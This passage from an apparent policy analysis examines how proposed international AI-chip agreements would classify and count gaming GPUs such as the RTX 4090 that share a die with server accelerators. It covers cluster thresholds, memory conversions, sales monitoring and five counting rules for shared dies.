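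Koopmanschap and Barten limit their study to AI accelerators and leave gaming GPUs to later research. They compare eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, and find that six would track chip production and seven would keep a registry of chip locations. Their own argument for tracking relies partly on HBM and advanced packaging, which gaming cards don't use.

The table applies each definition to two products made from the AD102 die.

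| Proposal | What it covers | RTX 4090 | L40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Specialized accelerators with fast links | No | Unclear, because it has no NVLink |
| Baker | Cutting-edge chips specialized for AI | Left open | Probably |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips that meet the US export criteria | Yes, by its TPP | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Any chip that buyers can effectively use for AI | Yes | Yes |
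| Koopmanschap and Barten | AI accelerators | No | Probably, although it has no HBM |

### The limit of 16 H100s

The MIRI draft requires governments to move every "covered chip cluster" into a facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is covered if its chips together have more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a combined TPP of 253,184) or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on the same task.

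For ordinary RTX 4090s, the number of cards needed to reach each limit is:

253,184 ÷ 5,285 = 47.9

1,280 ÷ 24 = 53.3

The 48th card therefore takes the group over the speed limit, before memory matters. If a workshop has rebuilt the cards with 48 gigabytes each, the memory calculation becomes:

1,280 ÷ 48 = 26.7

A group of 27 rebuilt cards exceeds the limit, although its combined TPP equals that of only nine H100s. The same die counts differently once a workshop has changed its board, so someone with 30 ordinary RTX 4090s could turn them into a covered cluster by doubling their memory.

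| Card | Cards needed to exceed the speed limit | Cards needed to exceed the memory limit | Cards in the smallest covered cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 | 48 |
| RTX 4090 with 48 GB | 48 | 27 | 27 |
| RTX 4090 D | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| L40 | 88 | 27 | 27 |
| L40S | 44 | 27 | 27 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 32 | 14 | 14 |
| H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The memory limit is the same for a rebuilt RTX 4090 as for an L40 or L40S. This is sensible because the extra memory is much of what makes the rebuilt card useful in a server. The memory limit also makes an ambiguity in the draft less important. The draft defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed as well as by TPP. Measured by 16-bit speed with 32-bit accumulation, an RTX 4090 counts as a sixth of an H100, so the speed limit would allow 95 cards, but the memory limit would still allow only 53 rebuilt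 ones.

### Who would cross it

Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to spare hobbyists. They point out that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. But 48 RTX 4090s cost only about $77,000 at their launch price, excluding the computers around them. Few individuals own that many, but a large gaming café might. Its cards would be in one place, so under the draft's wording they would form a covered cluster even if customers used them only for games. So would 48 boxed cards in a shop's storeroom.

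Negotiators could solve this by exempting shops and cafés that agreed to occasional visits. Finding hidden clusters would be harder. At full power, 48 RTX 4090s draw about 22 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten found that even a facility with 100 H100-equivalents, which uses about 100 kilowatts, fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive external features.

Governments would therefore depend on sales records. Under the draft, they would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 4090s are just over that amount, with a combined TPP of about 15,850. A buyer could collect 48 cards in 24 purchases of two, none of which would reach the threshold.

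Such a cluster would be of limited use for training. Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. They calculate that 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. At the speed researchers measured when training Llama 13B, 47 RTX 4090s would need three to six weeks to reach the lower threshold and six to 12 years to reach the upper one.

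The greater danger is that training methods will improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. To maintain the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 48 RTX 4090s to 16 after one year, 5 after two and 2 after three. At that point the rule would cover some ordinary enthusiasts. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research partly to prevent this. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible, and think it would be morally undesirable even if it were.

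Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues would regulate clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that Aguirre would regulate those above 10¹⁸. If these are 16-bit operations, the limits correspond to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, or about 300 and 3,000 RTX 4090s at their fastest 16-bit speed. Gaming cafés and hobbyists would be unlikely to reach either limit.

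### The draft's rules for chip production

Article VI of the MIRI draft covers new chips. Inspectors would monitor manufacturing from the production of HBM and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Governments could also limit how many AI chips companies produce each year.

Article VI would require every new AI chip to go into a declared cluster. This rule suits the H100 but causes a problem for gaming cards. If an RTX 4090 counts as an AI chip because buyers can repurpose it, nobody could buy a new one for a home computer. Article V, however, allows people to keep small numbers of AI chips outside monitored facilities, so negotiators would have to reconcile the two articles.

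The commentary on Article VI suggests a narrower test, identifying current AI chips by features that include large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. The AD102 has such circuits, called tensor cores, but no HBM. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to an annex that governments would write later.

If the annex excluded gaming GPUs, they would still count as advanced chips, which include any chip made with a 28-nanometer process or better. Sales to countries outside the agreement would need authorization, but Article VI would not restrict sales inside it. China would be a founding member, so the workshops there could keep buying gaming cards without appearing in any record of AI chips.

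### Five ways to count a shared die

A simple example shows what is at stake in the choice of a counting rule. Suppose Nvidia turns 100,000 AD102 dies into 80,000 RTX 4090s and 20,000 L40Ss, and buyers use 10% of the gaming cards and 90% of the server cards for AI. These shares are invented. The computing power actually used for AI is then:

(8,000 × 5,285 + 18,000 × 5,864) ÷ 15,824 = about 9,300 H100-equivalents

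The table shows what governments would record under five different rules.

| Rule | Recorded H100-equivalents | Error | Who must cooperate | Cost to ordinary buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every die as an AI chip | 37,600 | 28,200 too high | Foundries and Nvidia | None for a simple tally, but high if controls follow each card |
| Exclude shared dies | 0 | 9,300 too low | Nobody | None |
| Count finished products | 7,400 | 1,900 too low | Nvidia, packaging companies and board makers | Small |
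| Limit gaming cards in the silicon | 7,400 | Depends on the limit | Nvidia and test companies | Lost features for some |
| Require separate dies | 7,400 | 1,900 too low | Nvidia and foundries | Probably higher prices |

The last three rules count only the 20,000 server cards. They miss about 2,700 H100-equivalents of AI work on gaming cards and include about 700 from server cards used for other work. These errors partly cancel out by coincidence. If buyers used 25% of the gaming cards for AI, the net shortfall would grow from 1,900 to about 5,900.

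#### Counting every die as an AI chip

The broad definition in the MIRI draft suggests this rule, but applying it to a foundry's tally is an inference. Governments would need only the foundries' tallies and, from Nvidia, the maximum speed of each design. The 37,600 in the table is calculated as if every die reached the full AD102's TPP of about 5,945.

A tally alone would not burden gamers, but the draft's other rules for AI chips would burden them heavily. Article V requires 14 days' notice and official approval for every transfer, so a student would need permission to sell a used RTX 4090. It also bans salvaging parts from broken or surplus chips without approval, which would hamper the conversion workshops but also stop ordinary repair shops from reusing a GPU.

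A total this far above actual AI use could also damage trust. One government might accuse another of hiding 28,000 H100-equivalents that were really in home gaming PCs. Governments could reduce that risk by reporting shared dies separately, as an upper limit. Both sides would then know that no secret project could have more than 37,600 H100-equivalents from those dies, even if they disagreed about how many were used for AI.

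#### Excluding shared dies

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming GPUs from their analysis, and Shavit excludes them from his monitoring scheme. Neither exclusion necessarily applies to server cards made from the same dies. But an agreement that identified AI chips only by HBM would cover neither the L40S nor the RTX 4090, so it would record nothing in the example.

The exclusion is attractive because it needs no cooperation and imposes nothing on gamers. But it also gives a government an obvious way to cheat, which is to order large numbers of dies without HBM, put them on server boards and declare none of them.

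Excluding gaming GPUs is reasonable in an agreement that covers only the largest training runs. Matching the total processing performance (TPP) of 10,000 H100s would take about 30,000 RTX 4090s, and the cards would still be poorly suited to frontier training. Scher and Thiergart are probably right that somebody would notice such a project. The exclusion doesn't suit an agreement with a limit of 16 H100s, because one workshop could supply enough cards in a day to exceed that limit.

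#### Counting finished products

Under the MIRI draft, the stages inspectors would monitor already include testing, packaging and assembly. Extending the count to gaming cards is an inference. In that case, inspectors would record each card's identifier, product name, speed and memory after the assembler finished the board.

Counting finished cards would replace the foundry's single total with separate counts of 80,000 RTX 4090s and 20,000 L40Ss. It would also require cooperation from many more companies, including the independent board makers that build gaming cards, so inspectors would lose much of the advantage of monitoring only a few foundries and HBM suppliers. Counting packaged GPUs by product code would involve fewer companies, but it would not show how much memory each card received.

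Ordinary buyers would hardly notice, as long as shops did not have to record their names.

Records of this kind would help with inspections of server cards. Baker describes visits in which inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask a data center to produce the matching chips. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips reveals it is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

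If 5% of a data center's chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The required sample is almost the same size whether the data center has 10,000 chips or a million. The method would not work for gaming cards in homes, even if inspectors had a right to enter. A missing card would prove little, because it could have been broken, sold or given away.

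Conversion would also make some records wrong, since a card rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory would still be listed with 24. But if the identifier is in the GPU itself, inspectors who find the rebuilt card in a server can trace it to the distributor that sold it. Finding hundreds of cards from one distributor would expose a bulk buyer, although other cards could remain undiscovered.

#### Limits in the silicon

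Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run finished models but are too inefficient to train new ones. They estimate that development and testing would take at least two years, plus time for mass production, and warn that this may prove impossible against a determined government. Some chips designed for running models already lack operations needed for training, but a skilled team might move those operations to other chips or find approximations.

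Applying this idea to gaming cards is an inference. Nvidia could add fuses to a shared die and blow them in the dies it sells for gaming cards. One fuse might stop the memory controllers from using more than 24 gigabytes. Another might slow the calculations used in AI training. Inspectors would count the dies after Nvidia had blown the fuses, without needing to visit the board makers.

If the limits cut a gaming card's AI speed by three-quarters, the unrecorded AI work in the example would fall from 2,700 H100-equivalents to about 700. But slowing the tensor cores could also slow games.

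A memory limit would avoid that problem. It would prevent the 48-gigabyte conversions and would barely affect most people who only play games, although video editors and people who run AI at home might want the extra memory. But owners could still run small models, or train medium-sized ones on many cards. The fuses would also not affect the RTX 4090s and 5090s that Nvidia has already sold.

#### Separate dies

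Governments could require companies to use different die designs for gaming cards and data-center accelerators. This rule is inferred from how Nvidia already makes the H100 and B200 and does not appear in the proposals above. A foundry could then report 80,000 gaming dies and 20,000 data-center dies on the day it made them, without help from board makers.

Nvidia would have to pay for an extra chip design and mask set. It would also have to forecast demand for each market months in advance, because it could no longer move dies between them. Gamers would probably pay some of the cost. The burden would be heavier for a small company such as Moore Threads, which has fewer sales to spread it over. Workstation cards would need a separate ruling, since professionals use them for both graphics and AI.

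Separate designs would not stop people from running AI on gaming cards. The gaming die would still have tensor cores, and a workshop could still put it in a server. But its designer could leave out circuits that help with AI training and do little for games, such as support for very large amounts of memory. A workshop could not then restore those features by bypassing a fuse, because the circuits would not be on the die.
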